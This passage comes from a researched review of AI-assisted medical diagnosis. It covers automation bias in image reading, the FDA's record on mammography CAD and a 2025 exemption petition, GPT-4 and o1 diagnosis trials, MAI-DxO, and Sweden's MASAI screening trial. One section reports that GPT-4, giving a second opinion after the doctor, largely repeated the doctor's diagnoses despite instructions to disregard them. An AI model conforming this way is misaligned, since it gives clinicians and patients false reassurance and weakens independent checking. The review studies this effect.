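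Explanations might make wrong advice more persuasive, but these imaging experiments did not isolate that effect. Dratsch and Kiani gave readers heat maps of the areas that had supposedly influenced the output, but did not compare this with showing the output alone. In the used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues, showing more of the model's reasoning made people less likely to correct its errors. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, says the fluent language of generative models plausibly increases automation bias, but found no study that tested this directly.

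### From harm on wrong cases to net harm

Suppose that an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, and that its wrong advice cuts readers' accuracy on those cases from 80% to 30%. The readers lose 50 points on one case in twenty, or 2.5 points overall. A gain of about 2.6 points on the other 95% would make up for this. If *e* is the share of cases on which the AI is wrong and *L* is the loss of accuracy on them:

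**gain needed on the other cases = *e* × *L* ÷ (1 − *e*)**

The gain needed to break even rises quickly as AI errors become more common. If the AI were wrong on 30% of cases, as in the mammogram experiment of Dratsch and colleagues, the same fall would lower overall accuracy by 15 points, and readers would need to gain 21 points on the remaining cases to offset it. Readers who start at 80% can gain at most 20, so assistance would lower their average accuracy even if they got all the remaining cases right.

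In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists made about four extra errors each on the 12 wrongly labelled cases when the AI's result was kept on file without a box. A gain of about five percentage points on the other 78 cases would offset those errors. The radiologists were more accurate with the AI than without it on correctly labelled cases, so the extra errors on the 12 do not establish net harm. Across all cases in the liver cancer experiment, pathologists made 804 correct diagnoses out of 880 with the model and 790 without it, even though its wrong predictions made them less accurate.

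### Planted errors, real errors and rare ones

The experiments exposed readers to very different rates of error:

| Experiment | Share of wrong output | Source of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | 30% | Invented by the researchers |
| Bernstein and colleagues | 13% | Invented by the researchers |
| Kiani and colleagues | 16% | The model's own |
| Rosbach and colleagues | Substantial errors on about half of the images | The model's own |
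| Taib and colleagues | 47% | The product's own, deliberately over-represented |

*An International Non-Inferiority Study for the Benchmarking of AI* (2023) tested eight commercial products on chest images and mammograms. The products missed 29% of the cases with a finding and raised false alarms on 7% of those without. Bernstein and colleagues cite a review that implies a miss rate of 13% and a false-alarm rate of 11% for chest X-rays. Newer products may do better, but these rates are a more realistic guide to how often AI errs than the errors planted in the mammogram experiment.

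By this measure, the chest X-ray experiment was fairly realistic. Its planted errors were misses in 9% of the cancers and false alarms in 18% of the healthy cases. The screening experiment exaggerated false alarms far more than misses. Its AI missed 35% of the cancers in the test set, close to the benchmark's 29%, but raised false alarms on 70% of the healthy cases.

Lower AI error rates would reduce the total damage only if readers remained about as good at catching each error. Readers might get worse at catching them, because someone who has seen the AI succeed hundreds of times has little reason to check it. In an editorial on the screening experiment, Paola Clauser, a breast radiologist at the Medical University of Vienna, similarly warns that even experienced radiologists who are used to an AI performing well might overlook a change after a software update (quoted in Hall, 2026, *Mammogram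 Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). None of the experiments in the table varied the error rate to test whether rarer errors are harder to catch.

Even if readers caught none of the AI's errors, its error rate would limit their loss of overall accuracy. If an AI is wrong on 5% of cases, and readers would get 80% of those cases right without it, its errors can lower their overall accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. A gain of 4.2 points on the remaining cases would offset that loss. But cancer is rare in screening, so an AI can be wrong on few mammograms and still miss a large share of the cancers.

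Suppose that the AI misses 20% of cancers and that readers' sensitivity on these falls by 32 points, as in the screening experiment. Overall sensitivity then falls by 6.4 points unless readers find more of the cancers that the AI flags. To offset the loss, their sensitivity on flagged cancers would have to rise by 8 points, which is impossible if they already find more than 92% of them unaided.

Gains on this scale may be possible where unaided sensitivity is low. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a 2025 study from Singapore, found that sensitivity rose with AI from 56.9% to 61.6% among junior residents and from 55.4% to 64.1% among senior residents. Consultants' sensitivity rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be chance. These figures already account for any cancers that readers missed because the AI had missed them.

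An approval based on such a net gain would be justified only while the AI's error rate stayed roughly the same. Clauser recommends that each institution regularly test its AI on a separate set of images representative of its own patients. A hospital could then detect a rise in the AI's misses without relying on the readers those misses might mislead.

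## Mammography software in the United States: approval tests against results in practice

When regulators approve software based on test results, they assume that any improvement seen in the tests will carry over to everyday work. The FDA approved the first computer-aided detection (CAD) system, software that marks suspicious spots on mammograms, in 1998, when tests suggested that it would help radiologists find more cancers. Two large studies of routine screening later found no improvement in accuracy.

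### The evidence behind the 1998 approval

R2 Technology, a Californian company, made the M1000 ImageChecker. The radiologist first read the film in the usual way, then switched on the software's marks and looked again at those areas. The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record gives the purpose as "minimizing observational oversights". The marks were meant to catch cancers the radiologist had failed to notice, rather than those seen and misjudged.

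When it announced the approval, the FDA (1998) said the device had improved radiologists' detection rate from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It cited the manufacturer's studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms. It also estimated that radiologists overlook about half of the 20 in 100 cancers they miss and mistake the other half for something benign.

Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, studied 1,083 cancers found by screening. For 427 of the cancers, the researchers also had the woman's previous mammogram, which radiologists had cleared. Panels of radiologists reviewed these earlier films without knowing the outcome and judged that 115 had warranted further tests. The detection software, which AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000) identifies as the ImageChecker,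 marked the cancer on 89 of the 115, or 77%.

That percentage measures what the software marked, not what radiologists did. Patients would gain that much only if radiologists acted on every correct mark, which is why Burhenne and colleagues wrote of a "potential" contribution. The FDA's figure may include the same assumption. If radiologists find 80 of 100 cancers and overlook 10, software that marks 77% of those 10 could raise the number found to 87.7, which matches the FDA's "almost 88". The match could be a coincidence, since the FDA's announcement did not explain the calculation.

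Burhenne and colleagues also checked whether the software increased false alarms. Fourteen radiologists recalled 8.3% of women for further tests before their facilities installed it and 7.6% afterwards, a difference that could be due to chance. But the instructions allow radiologists only to add recalls after seeing the software's marks, not to withdraw them. The slight fall therefore suggests that something else had changed, and this kind of comparison could easily have hidden extra recalls caused by the software.

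### Payment and routine use

In 2002 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, increased its payment for mammograms read with computer-aided detection (CAD), whether or not the software found more cancers. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that CAD then spread rapidly despite sparse evidence that it improved accuracy. By 2008 radiologists were using it for 74% of mammograms, according to the review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging*.

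Joshua Fenton and colleagues published a 2007 study of CAD's effect in routine screening. NEJM Clinician summarises the study, which followed 43 facilities and compared the seven that adopted CAD during that time before and after adoption. Lehman and colleagues later compared digital mammograms that radiologists had read with and without CAD. The ASCO Post's *Study Finds No Improvement in Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography* gives their main results.

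| | Fenton and colleagues (2007) | Lehman and colleagues (2015) |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 222,135 | 323,973 |
| Mammograms | 429,345 | 495,818 with CAD, 129,807 without |
| Facilities | 43 | 66 |
| Specificity | Fell from 90.2% to 87.2% | No difference |
| Cancer detection | No clear improvement for invasive cancer | No difference in sensitivity, or in detection of cancer overall or invasive cancer |

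In Fenton's study, the fall in specificity raised the number of false alarms from 98 to 128 per 1,000 healthy women. The share of women with a positive result who had cancer fell from 4.1% to 3.2%. The biopsy rate also rose, but Fenton and colleagues saw no clear link between the extra biopsies and better detection of invasive cancer, as AuntMinnie's *NEJM study pans CAD, draws attention and criticism* reports.

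Seven facilities are a narrow basis for judging the software, and they had only just adopted it, so their radiologists might have improved with practice. Lehman's study deals with this objection better because all its mammograms dated from after 2003. By then, the researchers argued in HealthDay's *Computer Aided Mammograms May Not Be Worth the Cost* (2015), radiologists should have known the software well. The 271 radiologists still showed no gain. Neither study assigned women to CAD at random, so differences between facilities or patients could have hidden a small benefit.

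Lehman and colleagues found that radiologists using computer-aided detection (CAD) detected more ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells that have not spread beyond a milk duct. Some of these growths would become invasive cancer and others would never cause harm, so finding more of them is not clearly a benefit.

Other studies had more favourable results. One published in 2008 found that CAD raised sensitivity with only a small rise in recalls, according to Yee's *Study finds that CAD improves mammography's sensitivity*. Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers measure sensitivity. They usually count a cancer as missed if it appears within a year or so of a clear mammogram. Suppose radiologists find 80 cancers and another 20 appear within the year, for a sensitivity of 80%. If CAD helps them find 8 more slow-growing cancers that would otherwise have appeared years later, the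 same 20 still appear. Sensitivity rises only to 81.5% (88 out of 108), although the radiologists found 10% more cancers.

This problem is unlikely to explain Lehman's result, because a gain of that kind would have raised the overall number of cancers found per 1,000 mammograms, which did not differ either. In a commentary on the study, Fenton called for Medicare to stop paying for the software. *Rescind Medicare coverage of CAD*, in The Hospitalist, is adapted from that commentary.

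### Why correct marks did not help

A mark helps only when it falls on a cancer that the radiologist has overlooked, which is very rare in screening. In Fenton's study, about one mammogram in 180 was from a woman diagnosed with cancer within a year. If CAD could reveal 8 more cancers in every 100, as the FDA's figures implied, a radiologist would see one useful mark in about 2,300 mammograms.

*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)*, a test of 19 radiologists, found that the software made an average of 2.8 marks per case. At that rate, a radiologist would have to examine about 6,400 marks to find a useful one. Dismissing a mark is almost always correct, and a radiologist who gets used to doing so will probably dismiss some useful marks too. According to Health Imaging's *AJR*, Robert Nishikawa and colleagues estimated that a radiologist who recognises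 only a third of the correct marks might read several thousand mammograms before finding the software useful.

Even a radiologist who distrusts the software's marks can produce many more false alarms. In Fenton's study, specificity fell by enough to add 30 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women. At 2.8 marks per mammogram, those women would have about 2,800 marks. A radiologist could dismiss 99% of them and still cause almost the whole increase by acting on the remaining 28 or so.

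The test with 19 radiologists gave a more encouraging result than Lehman's study, because its conditions differed from screening. Of its 120 cases, 31 were earlier mammograms of women whose cancers had appeared between screening rounds. The software marked the cancer in 16 of them, so about one case in eight carried a correct mark. These readers therefore had much more reason to take each mark seriously than a radiologist in a screening clinic has. With CAD, their sensitivity rose from 32.2% to 42.1%, but the share of healthy women they recalled also rose, from 16.9% to 23.9%.

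Some radiologists may also have searched less carefully because they expected the software to catch what they missed, as readers may have done in the experiment by Taib and colleagues. The FDA's instructions guarded against this by requiring a full reading before the marks appeared, but a busy radiologist could shorten that reading. The cancers missed this way could offset the additional cancers found because of correct marks.

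### What the FDA asks for now

In 2020 the FDA moved detection software for mammograms and some other images from class III, its strictest category, to class II. A class III device needs full premarket approval. For most class II devices, the manufacturer submits a notification called a 510(k), and the FDA must find the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The FDA also sets requirements for particular types of device, called special controls.

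Ridley reports in *FDA finalizes easier rules for CADe software* that the special controls for detection aids require results showing that the device "improves reader performance in the intended use population". Of the four comparisons, this is the test for augmentation. The manufacturer must also describe how the software performs alone, but does not have to test whether the assisted radiologist does better than the software.

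The *Reference Guide for Testing Expectations for AI/ML-Enabled SaMD* (2025) describes what the FDA expects in practice. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, based the guide on 26 recent clearances and the FDA's guidance. All four types of device in the table need a standalone accuracy test.

| Device type | What the radiologist receives | Further evidence |
|---|---|---|
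| Detection aid | Marks on suspicious areas | Reader study with and without the device |
| Diagnosis aid | A score for an area that the radiologist selects | Reader study, often with biopsy results or long follow-up as the standard |
| Combined aid | Marks and an assessment of them | Reader study |
| Triage tool | An alert, or a change in the order of the queue | Time to notification |

Aorta-CAD, a detection aid for abnormalities of the aorta on chest X-rays, was tested both alone and with radiologists. On 5,000 images, the software alone had a sensitivity of 91.0% and a specificity of 89.6%. In a separate reader study of 244 cases, radiologists' AUC improved significantly when they used it. The standalone test could be much larger because no radiologist had to read the images twice. A larger test gives more reliable figures for rare conditions, particular scanners or small groups of patients.

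The standalone test cannot show whether radiologists accept correct output and reject wrong output. A reader study measures this directly, usually by having every reader interpret every case with and without the device. Because the same people read the same cases, differences between radiologists or patients cannot explain the result, as they might in Fenton's or Lehman's data. But a reader study usually includes a much higher proportion of cancers than a clinic would see, since otherwise it would need thousands of readings to include a few. It also tends to last days or weeks, too short to show the habits radiologists form over years of seeing mostly useless marks.

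Triage tools are meant only to bring urgent scans forward and leave the diagnosis to the radiologist, so the FDA looks for evidence of speed. However, a fast alert does not lead to faster treatment if nobody is free to read the scan. Errors can also delay patients. Suppose that ten scans are waiting and each takes six minutes to read. An urgent scan in eighth place will wait 42 minutes, or 54 minutes if the tool misses it and wrongly moves the two scans behind it to the front. A timing test also does not show whether radiologists read a scan less carefully because the tool did not flag it.

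### A petition to skip the review

In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which sells radiology AI in more than 40 countries, asked the FDA to exempt much of this software from 510(k) review (Federal Register, 2025). The exemption would cover all four types of device in the table if the manufacturer already had clearance for a related product. A manufacturer with a cleared triage tool would qualify only for further triage tools, but one with any cleared detection or diagnosis aid would qualify for all such aids. The manufacturer would also have to train users and monitor the device after release.

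Carey reports in *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* that the petition blamed the American rules for an "innovation gap". Companies often seek clearance in the United States for only a few of the findings their products can detect elsewhere. Harrison.ai says radiologists in other countries can use software that looks for more than 100 findings on a chest X-ray. A reader study for so many findings would need enough cases of each, and every radiologist would have to read all the cases twice.

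The petition would have kept the special controls. Manufacturers would still have had to show that detection aids improved radiologists' performance, but the FDA would no longer have checked the evidence before the product went on sale. A public comment on the petition went further, proposing standalone studies as the main evidence "in lieu of" reader studies. After the FDA's decision, Harrison.ai endorsed this idea in a post on its website, *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*. The company, which would save money under such a rule, argued that standalone studies are enough because clinicians routinely check AI recommendations and put them in context.

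The American College of Radiology (2026), which represents more than 40,000 physicians and medical physicists, responded with concerns and conditions but did not express outright opposition. Its members doubted that one clearance proved a company competent to develop other devices, and they feared that hospitals would have to do the checking without pay. The college suggested that reader studies might matter less if only people qualified to read images unaided could use the devices. In that case, it said, the FDA could consider replacing the requirement for improved reader performance with standalone criteria.

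CAD's history counts against that suggestion. The promising result in Burhenne's study was for the software alone. The radiologists in Lehman's study were qualified to read mammograms unaided, and CAD still did not measurably improve their performance. The college said the role of these devices was "augmenting—rather than substituting for—expert clinical judgment", but a standalone test cannot measure whether a device helps a radiologist. Supporters of standalone tests can fairly reply that reader studies also failed to predict CAD's effect in practice. That is a reason to monitor devices after approval, but not to drop reader studies, which are the only tests before approval that include the radiologist.

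The present system makes it difficult to track devices after approval. The college pointed out that radiologists who disagree with an AI rarely file a report with the FDA and more often just record their own conclusion. It therefore wanted manufacturers to take part in an independent national registry. RSNA (2026) opposed the exemption, partly because AI failures, such as missed findings, can occur without any visible sign of malfunction.

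### The FDA's refusal

By law, the petition would have succeeded automatically if the FDA had not responded within 180 days. The agency rejected it on 1 April 2026. In *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*, Carey describes the 16-page letter and notes that most of the more than 45 public comments had opposed the exemption.

The FDA argued that a previous clearance does not show that a manufacturer can develop or test its next device properly. It had looked at all the submissions for one type of CAD device over several years and found that it had put every one on hold, in each case partly because of problems with the performance tests or their results. Many of the manufacturers already had authorisation for another CAD device. Harrison.ai argued from the same record that if every application runs into trouble, the FDA may be asking for the wrong evidence. The number of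 holds does not show which view is right, because a hold could result from a poor study or an excessive demand by the FDA.

The letter also rejected the petition's grouping of detection and diagnosis aids. A manufacturer tests whether a detection aid finds the right areas, and whether a diagnosis aid gives the right score to an area the user has already chosen. Experience with one test therefore does not prove competence in the other.

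Another of the FDA's reasons is relevant to the claim that clinicians check AI output. One criterion for an exemption is that users could readily detect any change that made a device less safe or effective before it caused harm. The petition said radiologists could do this by looking at the images. The FDA replied that a doctor reading a screening mammogram often cannot tell a correct mark from a false alarm without a biopsy. Radiologists who disagree with the software may therefore have no way of knowing at the time whether it is wrong.

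The refusal left the requirement for improved reader performance in place. Instead of the exemption, the FDA suggested predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer specifies updates in advance and can then make them without a new submission each time. Harrison.ai welcomed the suggestion but said such plans do not lower the standard of evidence for software that looks for many findings at once. According to Innolitics, the FDA is especially likely to want a reader study when a detection aid's output or purpose differs from that of the device already on the market. An update that adds new findings could therefore still need a reader study.

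## Diagnosis with chatbots: doctors and patients who did worse than the AI they consulted

Mammography software marks the same spots for every radiologist who opens an image, but a chatbot's answer depends on what the user types. Anyone testing the AI alone must therefore decide who supplies its input, as with the liver cancer model, whose input the pathologists selected. In a trial from late 2023, researchers wrote the questions for the AI-alone test and the doctors wrote their own. The AI alone scored far higher than the doctors using it.

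### No clear benefit from GPT-4

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, randomly assigned 50 American doctors to two groups of 25. About half were residents, who are still in specialist training. Both groups could use their normal references, such as Google and UpToDate, an online medical reference. One group could also use OpenAI's large language model GPT-4, through the paid version of ChatGPT. The researchers told the other group not to use any language model.

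Each doctor had an hour for up to six written cases, which gave real patients' history, examination findings and laboratory results. The cases had never been published, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training. For each case, the doctors named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked every part of an answer without knowing which group it came from.

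| | Median score | Difference from doctors without GPT-4 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors without GPT-4 | 74% | |
| Doctors with GPT-4 | 76% | 2 points (−4 to 8) |
| GPT-4 alone | 92% | 16 points (2 to 30) |

The differences account for variation between doctors and cases, so they do not exactly match the gaps between the medians. The intervals show which true differences are reasonably compatible with the data. GPT-4 could have helped the doctors by several points without the trial detecting it, because Goh and colleagues chose the number of cases to detect a difference of eight points. The interval for GPT-4 alone is very wide because it is based on three attempts at each of six cases.

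### Why the AI alone was not the AI the doctors used

In the AI-alone test, a researcher gave GPT-4 the full text of each case and the questions, with instructions that the team had refined beforehand. The doctors were not trained to write instructions for the chatbot and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Nine of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had used a chatbot no more than once before.

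Many participants used GPT-4 more like a search engine, according to *AI in Medicine* (Handler, 2024), an account from Stanford, where several of the researchers work. A doctor who asks for the common causes of fever with a rash will get a general list, even if GPT-4 would have identified the disease if given the full case.

The doctors could therefore have done worse than GPT-4 either because they never got its best answer or because they got it and rejected it. Only rejecting it would be automation neglect. Suppose GPT-4 names the right disease in 90 of 100 cases when given the full text, but in only 76 when doctors ask it narrower questions. If the doctors are right in 75, their questions account for 14 of the 15 lost cases. Persuading them to trust the chatbot more would then achieve almost nothing, but having them paste in the whole case could help a lot. The published scores do not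 show how much of the real gap comes from each cause.

The 92% score therefore measures GPT-4 working with the researchers' instructions and a well-prepared case. An approver could reasonably rely on it for a product that automatically supplied the same instructions and the full record. Goh and colleagues suggest that hospitals could build such instructions into their systems. They also warn against using the result to justify diagnosis without a doctor, because clinicians had selected and summarised the information in every case.

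### A gain in decisions about treatment

Some of the same researchers ran a larger trial between November 2023 and April 2024, reported in *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*. The trial tested management reasoning, or deciding what to do for a patient. For example, a doctor who finds a suspicious lump in the lung might order an immediate biopsy for a patient who is unlikely to return, but only repeat scans for one with a short life expectancy. These decisions often have no single right answer, so a panel of experts agreed on how to mark them.

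The 92 doctors worked through up to five cases, receiving the information in stages. Those with GPT-4 averaged 43.0%, and those with only conventional references averaged 35.7%. After adjustment, the difference was 6.5 points, with an interval of 2.7 to 10.2. This does not clearly contradict the earlier trial, whose interval of −4 to 8 includes a gain of 6.5. The later trial had more doctors and gave a more precise estimate.

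Longer answers explain part of the gain. The graders gave credit for appropriate suggestions but took nothing off for wrong ones, so adding suggestions from GPT-4 could raise a doctor's score but not lower it. When the researchers adjusted for answer length, the advantage fell to 3.7 points. The doctors with GPT-4 also spent about two minutes longer on each case, but adjusting for time reduced the advantage only to 5.4 points.

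GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, marginally above the doctors using it. After adjustment, it led the doctors without it by 7.3 points, but this difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval −0.7 to 15.4). The researchers had only 25 responses from GPT-4 alone, compared with 178 from the doctors using it. An approver who required a statistically significant improvement over unaided doctors would therefore accept the assisted doctors and reject GPT-4 alone, despite its slightly higher score. A test of parity would be easier for GPT-4 alone to pass, because the data suggest that it scored at worst slightly below the unaided doctors.

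### A system that compares two opinions

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tried to fix the problem that Goh's trial had revealed. They used the same six cases and marking scheme, but gave GPT-4 standing instructions for working with a doctor. The doctor pasted in the whole case. GPT-4 analysed it, then produced a table comparing its diagnoses with the doctor's, including where they disagreed and a critique of each diagnosis. A facilitator demonstrated the procedure at the start of every session.

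The researchers randomly assigned 70 doctors to see GPT-4's analysis either before or after giving their own.

| | Average score | Gain over conventional references (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional references only | 75% | |
| GPT-4's analysis after the doctor's | 82% | 6.8 points (4.0 to 9.6) |
| GPT-4's analysis before the doctor's | 85% | 9.9 points (4.7 to 15) |
| GPT-4 alone | 87% | |

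The abstract gives 90% for GPT-4 alone, close to the median of 89.5%. GPT-4's lead over the assisted doctors was not statistically significant, but its score comes from only 30 responses, so a real gap of several points is possible. The trial therefore supports the claim that doctors do better with AI than without it, but shows no sign that they do better than AI alone.

Every group used AI at some point. The 75% comes from the doctors who answered before seeing GPT-4's analysis, so part of their rise to 82% afterwards could be due to a second look at the case. The doctors who saw the analysis first did not get a second look. The 75% is close to the 74% that unaided doctors scored on the same cases in Goh's trial, which makes it a credible baseline.

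It is less certain that the comparison table caused the improvement. Everett and colleagues attribute the gain to tailoring GPT-4 for collaboration, because GPT-4 working alone scored about the same as in the earlier trial. However, only 8% of their participants were new to generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier trial by their count. The demonstration and having whole cases pasted in could also have produced much of the gain by ensuring that doctors saw GPT-4's full analysis. A third group using ordinary ChatGPT with the whole case pasted in would have helped separate these explanations.

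Whether doctors saw GPT-4's analysis first or second mattered most for the decisions that would affect a patient. Those who saw it first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, but the two groups were equally good at listing evidence for and against each diagnosis. The overall score obscures this difference because only 2 of its 19 marks are for the final diagnosis. GPT-4's 16-point lead over unaided doctors in Goh's trial equals about three marks, and a doctor could lose that many and still name the right disease.

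GPT-4 may have done worse when it went second partly because the doctor's answer influenced it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in GPT-4's list 48% of the time when it went second and 3% when it went first, even though it had instructions to disregard the doctor's answer. A second opinion that repeats the first gives false reassurance, and a test of the AI alone cannot detect this problem because it doesn't include a doctor's answer. This is a practical reason to obtain the two opinions independently.

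### Harm from the chatbot's own mistakes

Readers of medical images often followed wrong suggestions that researchers had planted. The chatbot trials included no planted errors, but GPT-4 made mistakes of its own. In one case it classified a patient's temperature of 99.6 °F as a fever, which the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention defines as at least 100.4 °F. The doctor noticed the mistake and corrected it.

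Doctors' answers sometimes got worse after they saw GPT-4's advice. Among the doctors in Everett's trial who answered before seeing its analysis, the score for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12, about 8% of the total. Even so, nearly all the doctors in the trial agreed that the tool's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

In the management trial, graders judged 4.2% of answers from doctors with GPT-4 highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% from doctors without it. They judged 8.5% of answers with GPT-4 and 11.4% without it to have a medium likelihood of harm. These figures do not clearly show that assistance made treatment more or less dangerous. Neither trial reported doctors' results separately for cases where GPT-4 was right and cases where it was wrong, so the average gains cannot show how well a doctor would resist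 a fluent but mistaken answer.

### Newer models and emergency patients

Later models have widened the gap between the AI alone and the doctors in these trials. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, gave the cases from Goh's trial and the management trial to o1-preview, an OpenAI model released in September 2024. Its median score on the diagnostic cases was 97%, compared with 92% for GPT-4. On the management cases it scored 86%, compared with medians of 42% for GPT-4 alone and 41% for doctors using GPT-4.

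Doctors with GPT-4 had matched GPT-4 alone on the management cases, but they scored far below the newer o1-preview. No doctors used o1-preview in these experiments, so their scores with it could have risen a lot or hardly at all. The comparison is also rough, because different graders marked the new answers and o1-preview answered each case only once. Still, a manufacturer that updates the model in an approved assistant cannot assume its users will improve as much as the model does.

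All these cases were tidy written summaries. Brodeur and colleagues also tested o1, the full version of the model, on the records of 79 patients admitted to hospital through a Boston emergency department. At three stages of each patient's care, two experienced doctors and o1 read the same text and each listed up to five possible diagnoses. The table shows how often the list contained the right diagnosis or something very close to it, as judged by graders who could rarely tell which lists came from the AI.

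| Stage | o1 | First doctor | Second doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nurse's initial assessment | 65.8% | 54.4% | 48.1% |
| Emergency doctor's assessment | 69.6% | 60.8% | 50.6% |
| Admission to hospital | 79.7% | 75.9% | 68.4% |

These figures come from the preprint of the study, which *Science* published in 2026. At the first stage, o1 was right in 52 cases and the better doctor in 43. At the admission stage, o1 led by only three cases, 63 to 60, which could easily be chance.

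Two doctors are also a small sample. Both specialized in internal medicine, although the headline of KIOS's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than ER doctors* implies that they worked in emergency medicine. Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that emergency doctors often focus less on the exact diagnosis than on how urgent a case is, where the patient should go and what to do immediately.

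The text that o1 read contained a lot of human judgement, including the nurse's presumptive diagnosis at the first stage, the emergency doctor's reasoning at the second, and the admitting doctor's assessment and plan at the third. The comparison was fair because the two doctors read the same notes. But when o1 scored 79.7% at admission, it was working from conclusions that other clinicians had reached after examining the patient, so the score does not show how well o1 would diagnose the patient without those conclusions.

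### What the doctors were not allowed to use

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) gathers more of the information itself. It directs one language model to play five doctors with different roles, such as ranking the possible diagnoses, challenging the leading one and avoiding needless tests. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. MAI-DxO began each case with a few sentences about the patient and had to ask questions and order tests to learn more. A second language model, which had the full case file, supplied the answers.

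MAI-DxO reached the right diagnosis in 79.9% of cases with moderate spending on tests, and in 85.5% when Microsoft's researchers set it up for maximum accuracy. The 21 practising doctors who tried the 56 most recent cases averaged 19.9%. The researchers described the system as four times as accurate as the doctors.

The 21 doctors, all generalists, could question the simulated patient and order tests, but could not use search engines, language models or any other online source of medical information. Nori and colleagues set this rule because the journal's cases are available online, so a search could have revealed the answers, and because they wanted to measure the doctors' "intrinsic diagnostic capabilities". They acknowledge that doctors in practice can consult references and colleagues, and would refer many such patients to specialists.

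*Science* published a peer-reviewed version of the research in October 2026. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft Claims Its New Medical AI Diagnostic Orchestrator Is Better at Diagnosing* reports that the doctors could now consult reference materials. They scored 36.1% on the journal's cases and MAI-DxO scored 83.2%. *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses* (Revell, 2026) described the system as more than twice as accurate as the doctors, a smaller advantage than previously claimed. Access to references probably helped the doctors, but other differences between the two versions may also have contributed to the 16-point rise in their score.

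The researchers added 325 cases from emergency department records. MAI-DxO scored 80.3% on these cases and the doctors scored 46.8%. This gap of 33.5 points was smaller than the 47-point gap on the journal's cases, which editors choose partly for their difficulty.

| Comparison | What the doctors without AI could consult | Doctors | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues | Google, UpToDate and other usual references | 74% | 92% |
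| Management trial | The same kinds of reference | 35.7% | 43.7% |
| Everett and colleagues | Google, UpToDate, PubMed | 75% | 87% |
| Brodeur and colleagues, first stage | The patient's written record | 54.4% and 48.1% | 65.8% |
| Nori and colleagues | The simulated patient only | 19.9% | 79.9% |
| MAI-DxO in *Science*, journal cases | The simulated patient and reference materials | 36.1% | 83.2% |

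Whether an AI matches doctors can depend on whether the doctors are allowed to use references. Suppose that doctors correctly diagnose 45% of a set of cases from memory and 65% with their usual references, while an AI diagnoses 60%. The AI does better than the doctors working from memory but worse than the doctors with references, and patients normally see a doctor who has references. MAI-DxO's lead was large enough to remain when doctors could use them. An AI with a smaller lead over doctors working from memory might have no lead over doctors in normal practice.

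Goh and colleagues used unpublished cases, so they could let both groups of doctors search freely without finding the answers. Hospital records that are not on the open web offer the same advantage, though the doctors still do not have the patient in front of them.

The ban on language models is different, because an unaided doctor is by definition one without the AI. But many doctors no longer work that way. In Everett's trial, 27 of the 70 participants already used generative AI at least weekly, although volunteers for such a trial are probably keener on it than most doctors. If the AI is to be compared with current practice, some of the doctors should have the chatbots they already use. In that trial, GPT-4 alone scored 12 points higher than unaided doctors, but only 2 to 5 points higher than assisted doctors.

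Even a fair comparison with individual doctors would leave out the specialists to whom they refer difficult patients. Nori and colleagues ask whether the right comparator is a single doctor or a hospital's whole team. Their journal cases also included no healthy people, so the test could not measure how often MAI-DxO would diagnose a serious disease in someone who had none. An approver would need that figure before approving the system for ordinary patients.

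### When the patient asks the questions

In all these studies, clinicians or an AI model had described the patient's condition in writing. Clinicians had prepared the cases in Goh's trial, and nurses and doctors had written the emergency records. MAI-DxO chose its own questions, but a model with access to the full file answered them in clinical language. Patients who consult a chatbot at home have to describe their own symptoms. They might omit one that seems unrelated, or ask only about the disease they fear. They might also be less likely than a doctor to notice a mistake such as the imaginary fever.

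The results with doctors therefore cannot support approving a chatbot for the public. An approver needs a trial that compares people who use the chatbot with people who use whatever they would otherwise turn to, such as a search engine. The trial should also report how the chatbot performs when given the full case. If it does well but its users do badly, their conversations would show whether they left out important facts or rejected good advice.

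## Swedish breast screening: a whole AI-supported pathway against two radiologists

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women in southwest Sweden either to an AI-supported pathway or to existing practice, in which two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. The pathway included the software, the radiologists and rules about who read which mammograms. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The AI-supported pathway found more cancers than existing practice, with 44% fewer readings.

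### How the pathway worked

European guidelines recommend two readers because the second finds some cancers that the first misses, but many countries are short of breast radiologists. The MASAI pathway kept the second reader only for the mammograms most likely to show cancer (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading in the Mammography Screening*).

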